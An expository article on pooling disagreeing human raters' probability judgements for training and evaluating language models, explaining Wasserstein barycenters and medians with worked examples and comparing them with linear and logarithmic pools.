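# Wasserstein barycenters for pooling the judgements of human raters who disagree

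## What is being pooled when raters disagree?

A Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average for probability distributions that accounts for how far apart the possible outcomes are. It is an alternative to averaging experts' probabilities, which statisticians have long done to combine their opinions. It could be used in artificial intelligence, because people who judge language models' answers often disagree, and developers have to combine their judgements before a model can learn from them. Most of the evidence on how well the barycenter works comes from statistics and forecasting, and little comes from judgements of this kind.

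### How human judgements reach a language model

The most common way to align a language model with human wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, called raters or annotators, judge a sample of answers. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer to a given prompt, and then train the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. They also use human judgements to evaluate finished models.

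A rater may score each answer on a fixed scale, as in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which raters score helpfulness from 1 to 5. More often a rater chooses between two answers, and sometimes also says how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later Nvidia dataset, raters gave a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no neutral option. Rankings are rarer. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Analysts often break a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers becomes six choices between two.

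With scores, developers adjust the reward model until the squared gap between its predictions and the raters' scores is as small as possible. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, so if one rater gives an answer a 1 and another gives it a 5, the model learns a 3. With choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

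$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one unit raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

This estimation also settles disagreements between raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for every answer, the fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each answer by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Developers who fit rewards this way are therefore using a rule to combine their raters' judgements, even if they never chose one.

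### Three distributions in one table of scores

Suppose three raters score four answers from 1 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The term "rater distribution" can refer to three things. The first is the group's distribution for one item. The column for answer 1 holds a 5, a 3 and a 1, so a third of the raters are at each score. The second is a personal rating scale, the way one person spreads scores over many items. Ana's row is half 4s and half 5s. The third is one person's probabilities over the possible outcomes for one item. Ana gave answer 1 a 5 but may have wavered, with 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4. Here the term has only the third meaning.

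To learn Ana's probabilities, we have to ask her for them. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small photographs. Each person gave the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label, and marked any labels that were definitely wrong. If someone gave 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the labels that the person had not ruled out. Classifiers trained on responses from about six of these people per image performed roughly as well as classifiers trained on single labels from 51 people per image, though each response took longer. The photographs had right answers, so this reduction in the number of raters may not carry over to matters of taste.

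A rater's distribution can also come from asking the same person the same question repeatedly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews survey research in which people answered the same political question quite differently months apart. One explanation is that a person holds a range of attitudes and reports whichever comes to mind. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts would then have a distribution of 75% on A and 25% on B.

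Preference datasets normally hold one judgement per person per item, so each rater's distribution puts all its weight on one outcome. The within-rater spread, meaning the variance of one person's own distribution, is therefore zero in the data, however unsure the person was.

Estimating a person's rating scale requires many scores from that person, preferably on items that everyone else scored too. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) applies Wasserstein barycenters to personal scales. People's scales differ for reasons that have little to do with the items. Ana and Ben put the four answers in nearly the same order, yet Ana's mean score is 4.5 and Ben's is 2.25. Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models for ratings and test results, estimates a rater's severity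 separately from the item. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol applied it to hate-speech ratings by nine language models and found that the models differed from human raters in severity and in their use of the scale. Training may also affect how raters use the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scores from one contractor's raters peaked near −2 and 2, and those from another's near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect either different instruction or easier prompts.

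Estimating the group's distribution requires several people to judge the same item, and they are only a sample of the population. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, distinguish the unobserved responses of the whole population from the few labels in the dataset. Even if we knew that exactly half the population chooses A and half chooses B, we could not tell whether there are two firm camps or whether everyone is undecided and answers at random. Only the first case is between-rater disagreement, where different people have different distributions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that without the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same counts.

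### How many raters judge each item

Preference datasets usually have one rater per item, or a handful. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares two well-known open datasets with its own, Community Alignment, built at Meta. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two more datasets.

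| Dataset | What a rater gives | Raters per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | comparison of answers | 1 | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| PRISM | comparison of answers | 1 | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | choice among four answers | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| MultiPref | choice between two, ties allowed | 4 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
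| HelpSteer2 | score from 1 to 5 for each answer | 3 to 5 | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | strength of preference, −3 to 3 | 3 to 5 | Wang and colleagues |

Datasets with more ratings per item exist mainly for safety. PluriHarms has 100 ratings per prompt, and DICES, a set of conversations with chatbots, has 123 per item according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). Such data are scarce enough elsewhere that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of human raters to generate ten votes for each of 1,000 test prompts.

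A small group of raters can misrepresent the population it is drawn from. If the population splits evenly between A and B, four raters drawn at random will be unanimous one time in eight. With 100 raters, the share who choose A will usually fall within ten percentage points of the population's share.

The choice of answers also limits what raters can disagree about. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide differences in the values that people wanted answers to express, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. If raters see four near-copies of the same answer, their agreement is weak evidence that they share a view.

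### How much of the disagreement is error?

Developers have mostly treated disagreement as noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes annotation error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from human label variation, where people judge the same thing differently for valid reasons. Recent evidence suggests that human label variation is common.

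Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause. Length contributed to about two fifths of them, and formatting, vague prompts and taste to many others. Hallucinations and other faults in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Overall, they attributed more than 75% of disagreements to individual taste or underspecified prompts. However, they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another about them.

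PluriHarms provides a more direct test because its raters also reported their backgrounds and values. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects were systematic in the sense that they were detectable, but they were small. Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the model allowed traits to interact, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts.

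When the demographic groups on a questionnaire explain little of the disagreement between raters, the rest can still come from consistent differences between individuals rather than noise. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that individual raters' habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do. Experts who rated the safety of mental-health answers also disagreed, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes to their different professional frameworks and norms.

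By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many judgements express no stable preference, and they tested this on PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random error that cancelled out would not produce these changes. They add that even consistent raters may be judging different things, since one may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. PluriHarms thus provides evidence for both views, because its ratings contain stable differences between people and a good deal of unreliability. A dataset with one judgement per person per item offers no direct way to separate the two.

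### Pooling rules and soft labels

A pooling rule is a function that turns several distributions into one. Most training pipelines produce a single target somehow, whether or not a single pooled distribution is desirable. Majority vote keeps the most common outcome and drops the rest. The mean score keeps one number, which is 3 for two 3s and also for a 1 and a 5. Pipelines can be more elaborate. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the item if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. Scores of −2, 1, 2 and 2 therefore become a 2, because the −2 is dropped before averaging. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

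*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) names the linear and logarithmic pools as the most common rules for whole distributions. Write $p_i(k)$ for the probability that rater $i$ gives to outcome $k$, and $w_i$ for the rater's weight, with weights that sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean, outcome by outcome:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(k) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(k)$$

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, with a constant $c$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

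$$p_{\text{log}}(k) = c \prod_i p_i(k)^{w_i}$$

If one rater gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being harmful and another gives it 0.5, equal weights produce 0.70 in the linear pool and 0.75 in the logarithmic pool. If each rater instead picks a single outcome, the linear pool is the histogram of the votes. The logarithmic pool is undefined once two raters pick different outcomes, because the product for every outcome then contains a zero and the products can't be rescaled to sum to one.

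A soft label is a training target that gives a distribution over labels instead of a single label. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the soft label is 70% for A and 30% for B, whereas majority vote would record only A. This soft label is a linear pool of votes, which can differ sharply from a pool of the raters' own probabilities. Collins and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every rater is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. All of them vote for the first label, so the soft label gives it 100%, while their probabilities for it average to 51%.

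The same arithmetic applies to groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a population's distribution as a weighted mixture of its groups' distributions, and show that the mixture can hide which group holds which views. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one prefer A. The pooled distribution is then split evenly, and a model that swaps the two groups' views still matches it perfectly.

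### Two meanings of "geometric averaging"

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses "geometric averaging" in its usual sense for probabilities, the geometric mean, as in the logarithmic pool. It combines the likelihoods $\pi(y_1)$ and $\pi(y_2)$ that a language model assigns to two answers as $\pi(y_1)^{p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}$, where $p$ is the soft label for the preferred answer. In the training loss, this multiplies the gap between the answers by $2p - 1$. A label of 0.95 leaves nine tenths of the gap and an even split leaves none, so the model learns nothing from a pair that raters like equally. Furuta and colleagues simulated the soft labels in their experiments using feedback from an AI model, so their gains are not evidence about disagreement among people.

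Geometric averaging can also mean averaging by the distances between outcomes, just as the average of several points is a point in the middle. The term has only this meaning here. On a scale from 1 to 5, the geometric average of a firm 1 and a firm 5 is a firm 3, a score that neither rater gave and that has zero probability in the linear pool.

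## How does a Wasserstein barycenter average distributions?

A Wasserstein barycenter averages the locations of probability, whereas the linear and logarithmic pools average the amounts of probability at each outcome. *The dimension of optimal plans in multi-marginal optimal transport* (2026) introduces the barycenter with this contrast. The theorems behind it come from mathematics and computer science rather than studies of raters, but they hold for distributions from any source, so they apply to ratings whenever their conditions are met.

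### Transport plans and distances

Suppose rater A is torn between giving an answer a 1 or a 2, with probability 1/2 on each, and rater B is equally torn between a 4 and a 5. Turning A's distribution into B's means moving probability up the scale. For every pair of outcomes, a transport plan gives the amount of probability that moves from one to the other. The amounts leaving an outcome must add up to A's probability for it, and the amounts arriving at an outcome must add up to B's.

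The ground cost is the stated cost of moving one unit of probability from one outcome to another. If the ground cost is the distance between the scores, the cheapest plan's total cost is the Wasserstein distance W1. If it is the squared distance, the square root of the cheapest plan's total cost is W2. With $\pi(x,y)$ for the amount that goes from $x$ to $y$:

$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{x,y} \pi(x,y)\,|x-y| \qquad\quad W_2(p,q) = \Big( \min_{\pi} \sum_{x,y} \pi(x,y)\,|x-y|^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

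For raters A and B, every plan is one of the following two or a blend of them. Each move in these two plans carries half of the probability.

| Plan | Moves | Cost with distance | Cost with squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 to 4, 2 to 5 | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 | (9 + 9)/2 = 9 |
| Crossed | 1 to 5, 2 to 4 | (4 + 2)/2 = 3 | (16 + 4)/2 = 10 |

W1 is therefore 3, and both plans achieve it. W2 is also 3, the square root of 9, but only the parallel plan achieves it, because one long move and one short move have a larger sum of squares than two medium ones.

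### Definition, existence and uniqueness

The mean of several numbers is the number with the least average squared distance to them. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, carried this definition over to distributions. Given rater distributions $p_i$ with weights $w_i$, a Wasserstein barycenter is a distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \, W_2^2(p_i, q)$$

The minimum itself is the Fréchet variance, which measures how far the raters' distributions lie from their barycenter.

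Agueh and Carlier proved that a barycenter exists whenever each distribution has a finite variance, which is always true on a bounded rating scale. *Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2015) extends this result to other powers of the distance and to many curved spaces.

Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, give a short proof that also shows how to build a barycenter. A matching combines the raters' outcomes into groups, each with one outcome from every rater and a probability. The probabilities of all the groups containing a given outcome must add up to that outcome's probability in its rater's distribution. Within a group, the point with the smallest average squared distance to the members is their weighted mean. To build a barycenter, we find the matching that makes this distance smallest on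 average across groups, then place each group's probability at its mean. Anderes, Borgwardt and Miller (2015), in *Discrete Wasserstein Barycenters*, describe the same matching as the one that makes the raters' outcomes as highly correlated as possible.

Agueh and Carlier proved that there is only one barycenter if at least one of the distributions "vanishes on small sets", which on a line means that no single score has positive probability. A bell curve meets this condition, but a distribution over the scores 1 to 5 never does. On a single scale the barycenter is still unique, but it may not be when raters score several attributes.

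### On one scale, average the quantiles

A rater's quantile function $Q_i(t)$ gives the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches $t$. Rater A's quantile function equals 1 for $t$ up to 1/2 and 2 for higher $t$.

If we draw $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then $Q_A(t)$ is a random draw from A's distribution and $Q_B(t)$ is one from B's. Using the same $t$ for both raters therefore produces the transport plan that matches low scores with low scores and high scores with high ones.

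No other plan is cheaper under squared distance. Take two scores $x_1 < x_2$ from A and two scores $y_1 < y_2$ from B. Crossing the moves costs more than keeping them in order, by

$$(x_1-y_2)^2 + (x_2-y_1)^2 - (x_1-y_1)^2 - (x_2-y_2)^2 = 2\,(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1) > 0$$

We can therefore uncross any crossed moves and save money each time, until only the ordered plan remains. Its cost gives W2:

$$W_2^2(p_A,p_B) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_A(t) - Q_B(t)\big)^2 \, dt$$

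W2 is the L2 distance between the quantile functions. L2 distance extends ordinary straight-line distance from lists of numbers to functions.

With this formula, the quantity that the barycenter minimises becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \, W_2^2(p_i,q) = \int_0^1 \sum_i w_i \big(Q_i(t) - Q(t)\big)^2 \, dt$$

where $Q$ is the quantile function of the candidate $q$. We can now treat each level separately. At any level $t$, the number with the least weighted squared distance to the raters' values is their weighted mean, so the best choice is

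$$Q(t) = \sum_i w_i \, Q_i(t)$$

A weighted mean of quantile functions is itself a quantile function. Quantile functions never decrease, and a weighted mean of functions that never decrease cannot decrease either, as Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2026) point out in *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions*. On a single scale, the barycenter is also unique, whether or not the distributions are smooth, because only one number minimises the squared distance at each quantile level.

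With equal weights on raters A and B, their quantiles average to (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 over the lower half of the levels and (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 over the upper half, so the barycenter puts probability 1/2 on each of 2.5 and 3.5. All of this probability is 1.5 points from its match in either rater's distribution, so the Fréchet variance is 1.5² = 2.25. The linear pool would instead put 1/4 on each of 1, 2, 4 and 5.

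Uneven probabilities need only a little more bookkeeping. Suppose one rater gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, while another gives 30% to a 2 and 70% to a 3. The quantile functions jump at the levels 0.6 and 0.3, which cut the range from 0 to 1 into three intervals:

| Levels | First rater | Second rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

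The barycenter puts 30% on 3, 30% on 3.5 and 40% on 4. Its mean is 3.55, the average of the raters' means, 4.4 and 2.7. The barycenter's mean is always the weighted average of the raters' means.

Normal distributions have a closed form. If rater $i$ has mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the quantile function is $m_i + s_i z(t)$, where $z$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging gives another normal distribution, with mean $\sum_i w_i m_i$ and standard deviation $\sum_i w_i s_i$. A rater with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 and another with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5 have a barycenter with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance between the two raters is also simple:

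$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2$$

For the raters just described, the formula gives 4 + 1 = 5. Scores from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed, but the formula may serve as an approximation on a scale from 0 to 100 when raters' distributions are roughly bell-shaped and not close to either end.

### Half points and the integer grid

With free support, the pooled distribution may use points between the original outcomes, such as 2.5, which neither rater could have given. Anderes and colleagues show that if $N$ equally weighted raters use the same evenly spaced scale, some barycenter needs only the points of a scale $N$ times finer. On a scale from 1 to 5, pooling two raters therefore requires half points at most, and pooling three requires thirds at most.

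A developer may instead want a distribution over the scores 1 to 5 themselves, for example to train a model that predicts one of five scores. This is fixed support, and here uniqueness fails. For any distribution with quantile function $Q$, the average squared distance to raters A and B is the Fréchet variance of 2.25 plus the squared gap between $Q$ and the barycenter's quantile function, averaged over all levels. In the lower half of the levels the barycenter sits at 2.5, and 2 and 3 are equally near. In the upper half it sits at 3.5, and 3 and 4 are equally near. We can split each half between its two nearest scores in any proportion, and the average squared distance is always 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Some of the minimisers are:

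| On 2 | On 3 | On 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

These results range from complete certainty about a 3 to an even split with nothing on 3. If a program returns whichever it finds first, the uncertainty of the pooled judgement is arbitrary. It is safer to compute the free-support barycenter, which is unique, and then round it by a stated rule. Dividing the probability at each half point equally between the two neighbouring scores gives the second row, which keeps the mean at 3 but raises the variance from 0.25 to 0.5.

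### The Wasserstein median

Using W1 without squaring turns the mean into a median. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, study the distributions that minimise $\sum_i w_i W_1(p_i,q)$. On a single scale, W1 is the average absolute gap between two quantile functions:

$$W_1(p_A,p_B) = \int_0^1 |Q_A(t) - Q_B(t)| \, dt$$

The median of several numbers has the least average distance to them, so the same level-by-level argument applies. A Wasserstein median is a distribution whose quantile function at every level equals a median of the raters' quantile functions at that level.

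Suppose a third rater, who is certain of a 3, joins A and B. The three values are then 1, 4 and 3 in the lower half of the levels and 2, 5 and 3 in the upper half. The median is 3 in both halves, so the Wasserstein median puts all its probability on 3. The barycenter puts 1/2 on 2.67 and 1/2 on 3.33. With an odd number of equally weighted raters, the median uses only scores to which some rater gave probability, so it never produces half points.

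The Wasserstein median is unique when no group of raters holds exactly half of the total weight. A and B each hold half, so the median at each quantile level can be anything between their two values, as long as the quantile function never decreases. A's distribution, B's distribution, the barycenter and the linear pool are all medians of this pair, each with an average W1 distance of 1.5 from A and B. If raters with identical distributions hold more than half of the weight, their distribution is the only median, however far away the others are. This helps against a few corrupt ratings, but it also means that a large minority can have no influence on the result.

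### Computing the barycenter

On a single scale, the barycenter can be computed exactly, mostly by sorting. If each rater supplies a list of equally likely scores, all of the same length, we sort the lists and average the lowest scores, then the second lowest, and so on. If each rater supplies probabilities, we collect the levels at which any rater's quantile function jumps and average the quantile functions within each interval between them, as in the table of uneven probabilities above. The number of intervals is at most the number of outcomes each rater used, added across raters, minus the number of raters, plus one. Anderes and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions there is always a barycenter with at most this many points.

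A linear programme is more general. This is a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints, for which standard software finds the optimum. We first choose a set of candidate points $y_j$. The unknowns are the pooled probability $a_j$ at each candidate and, for each rater $i$, a transport plan $\pi^{(i)}$ from the pooled distribution to that rater's outcomes $x_k$:

$$\min \sum_i w_i \sum_{j,k} \pi^{(i)}_{jk}\,|y_j-x_k|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k \pi^{(i)}_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j \pi^{(i)}_{jk} = p_i(x_k), \quad \pi^{(i)}_{jk} \ge 0$$

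With three raters and the five scores as candidates, there are only 80 unknowns. Any ground cost can replace the squared distance.

The programme finds a best distribution on the candidate set, which need not be a barycenter. To guarantee a barycenter, we have to include every weighted mean of one outcome from each rater, as *An LP-based, Strongly-Polynomial 2-Approximation Algorithm for Sparse Wasserstein Barycenters* (2017) does in its exact version. The number of such means can grow exponentially with the number of raters. We can reduce the computation by using only the outcomes to which some rater gave probability. The average squared distance is then at most twice the minimum, according to Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021) in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*. Suppose one rater is certain of a 1 and another is certain of a 5. If the only candidates are 1 and 5, every mixture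 of them has an average squared distance of 8, whereas certainty about a 3 has 4. The programme could return certainty about a 1. On a rating scale, including all the scores, used or not, adds very little computation.

Another approach is to let the points move. *A Fast Globally Linearly Convergent Algorithm for the Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2018) notes that optimising the points and their probabilities together is a non-convex problem, so a solution can be better than all its neighbours (a local minimum) without being the best. A common method alternates between improving the probabilities for the current points and improving the points for the current probabilities. Heinemann, Munk and Zemel (2021), in *Randomised Wasserstein Barycenter Computation*, warn that this method is slow and can settle on a local minimum.

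### What entropic regularisation does to the answer

For large problems, most software uses an approximation called entropic regularisation, which adds a penalty to the cost of each plan. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the plan's relative entropy, which is smallest when the plan spreads probability evenly over all pairs of outcomes. The penalty makes the best plan easy to find with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) describes as a series of projections. For two distributions, the algorithm starts with a table whose entries are $\exp(-c/\varepsilon)$, where $c$ is the ground cost of each pair. It then rescales the rows so that their sums match one distribution, rescales the columns so that their sums match the other, and repeats until both match.

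To compute a barycenter, we keep one table per rater. In each round, we first adjust each table so that its column sums match that rater's probabilities, and then adjust all the tables so that their row sums match one common distribution. This distribution is the weighted geometric mean of the tables' current row sums. The logarithmic pool also uses a weighted geometric mean, although it is a quite different rule.

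Portales, Pauwels and Cazelles (2025) compare running times in *Sample complexity of optimal transport barycenters with discrete support*. Computing exact transport between two distributions on $n$ points takes time of order $n^3 \log n$, while the Sinkhorn algorithm takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon$.

For a given $\varepsilon$, however, the iterations converge to the solution of the regularised problem, not to a barycenter. If every rater is certain of a 3, for example, the barycenter puts all its probability on 3, but the usual regularised solution also gives some to scores that every rater ruled out. Its probability for each score $j$ is proportional to $\exp(-(j-3)^2/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 56% on 3, 21% on each of 2 and 4, and 1% on each of 1 and 5.

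Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020), in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, calculated this blur for normal distributions under squared distance. If all the distributions have variance $\sigma^2$, the regularised barycenter has the right mean but a variance of $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon/2$. If the penalty compares each plan with the product of the two distributions rather than with an even spread, the variance is too small, at $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon/2$, and the barycenter collapses to a single point once $\varepsilon/2$ reaches the distributions' average variance. To correct these errors, they subtract from the regularised cost between two distributions the average of the costs of transporting each to itself. The barycenter then has exactly the right variance if the distributions' variances are equal, and otherwise one between the smallest and the largest.

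The obvious alternative is to make $\varepsilon$ small. Heinemann and colleagues explain that as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the regularised solution approaches the unregularised solution with the greatest entropy. For raters A and B on the integer grid, that solution puts 1/4 on 2, 1/2 on 3 and 1/4 on 4, the same answer as dividing the half points equally. But small values make the computation slow and numerically unstable. On a scale from 1 to 5 the largest squared distance is 16, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the corresponding entry of the table is $\exp(-800)$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms avoids much of this problem but loses much of the speed.

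Scores on a single scale don't need any of this, because the exact answer takes only a few additions. Anyone who uses a standard Sinkhorn routine for them anyway should compare $\varepsilon/2$ with the raters' own variances. A and B each have a variance of only 0.25, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would roughly double the apparent uncertainty.

### Several attributes at once

Raters may score helpfulness, accuracy and brevity separately, so that each outcome is a point in several dimensions. Sorting no longer works, because such points have no natural order. Even for normal distributions, the standard deviations give way to covariance matrices, which also record how attributes vary together. The barycenter's covariance matrix $S$ is then the solution of an equation in which $S$ appears on both sides:

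$$S = \sum_i w_i \big( S^{1/2} \Sigma_i S^{1/2} \big)^{1/2}$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is rater $i$'s covariance matrix. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues solve this by iteration. They start with a guess, compute the optimal transport map from it to each rater's distribution, average these maps, apply the average to the guess, and repeat with the result. They prove that the process converges to the barycenter, and it did so quickly in their simulations.

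Altschuler and Boix-Adserà proved that computing a Wasserstein barycenter of general distributions is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of distributions, the number of points in each and the number of dimensions. Their proof relies on the difficulty of matching outcomes into tight groups. Choosing one point from each of many sets so that the chosen points lie close together is as hard as finding a large group of mutually linked nodes in a network, a classic hard problem. Approximating the barycenter closely is also hard, under a slightly stronger assumption, and so is computing the Wasserstein median. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions, however, can be computed in polynomial time in any number of dimensions.

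The result concerns the worst case and applies only when both the number of raters and the number of dimensions grow. If either is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms exist. For example, if five raters each spread their probability over four combinations of scores, there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 candidate points, and the linear programme has about 21,500 unknowns, which is routine to solve. Twenty such raters scoring two attributes from 1 to 5 need a grid of 81 × 81 points and about 530,000 unknowns, which is manageable. With twenty raters and five attributes, the grid has 3.5 billion points, and approximation becomes necessary. One option is a sliced barycenter, which replaces W2 with an average of one-dimensional distances along many directions, though this changes the quantity being minimised. If each rater gives just one score per attribute, as in most preference datasets, every distribution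 is a single point and the barycenter is the mean of those points.

A more serious difficulty with several attributes is that even two raters can have more than one barycenter. Suppose they score helpfulness and brevity from 1 to 5. Rater C thinks the answer either fails on both or succeeds on both, with probability 1/2 on (1, 1) and 1/2 on (5, 5). Rater D thinks it succeeds on exactly one, with 1/2 on (1, 5) and 1/2 on (5, 1). Each of C's points is 4 away from each of D's, so every transport plan is optimal. Matching (1, 1) with (1, 5) and (5, 5) with (5, 1) gives a barycenter with 1/2 on (1, 3) and 1/2 on (5, 3), so brevity is certain to be 3 while helpfulness is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The other matching gives 1/2 on (3, 1) and 1/2 on (3, 5), which reverses the two attributes. Any mixture of these two barycenters is also a barycenter. If the scale allowed tenths of a point, moving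 D's brevity scores 0.1 towards the middle would leave only a barycenter close to the first, and moving D's helpfulness scores instead would leave only one close to the second.

Yet C and D agree about each attribute taken alone. Both give helpfulness an even chance of a 1 or a 5, and both do the same for brevity. Pooling each attribute separately, by averaging quantiles, would leave the helpfulness and brevity distributions unchanged, which no joint barycenter does. Separate pooling loses how the attributes go together, which is all that C and D disagree about. But if a developer only needs a distribution for each attribute, separate pooling is the better choice, because it gives an exact, unique result and takes little computation for any number of raters.

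## Where does it differ from averaging the probabilities?

On a single scale, the linear pool and the barycenter both average the raters' cumulative probability curves, but in different directions. The height of a rater's curve at 3 is the probability of a score of 3 or less. The linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each score, while the barycenter averages the scores at which the curves reach each height. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging. The logarithmic pool does neither, since it multiplies the raters' probabilities for each score.

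### Three pairs of raters

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how far apart the raters are. In each of these cases, two equally weighted raters judge one answer from 1 to 5:

| | Opposite ends | Same shape, different location | Near agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | certain of 1 | 25% on 1, 50% on 2, 25% on 3 | 50% on 3, 50% on 4 |
| Second rater | certain of 5 | 25% on 3, 50% on 4, 25% on 5 | 40% on 3, 60% on 4 |
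| Linear pool | 50% on 1, 50% on 5 | 12.5% on 1 and on 5, 25% on each of 2, 3 and 4 | 45% on 3, 55% on 4 |
| Logarithmic pool | undefined | certain of 3 | 44.9% on 3, 55.1% on 4 |
| Barycenter | certain of 3 | 25% on 2, 50% on 3, 25% on 4 | 40% on 3, 10% on 3.5, 50% on 4 |

The logarithmic pool fails when raters are at opposite ends of the scale and give the other scores zero probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, defines it only for raters who give every outcome some probability. An analyst can get an answer by adding small probabilities that the raters were never asked about, but the result depends on how they are spread. If each rater has 96% on the chosen score and 1% on each of the others, the logarithmic pool puts 43% on 1 and 43% on 5, much like the linear pool. If the probabilities instead fall away from 1 and 5 like two equally wide bell curves, the logarithmic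 pool peaks at 3, like the barycenter. The barycenter is less sensitive to the added probabilities, and still puts 92% on 3 when they are 1% each.

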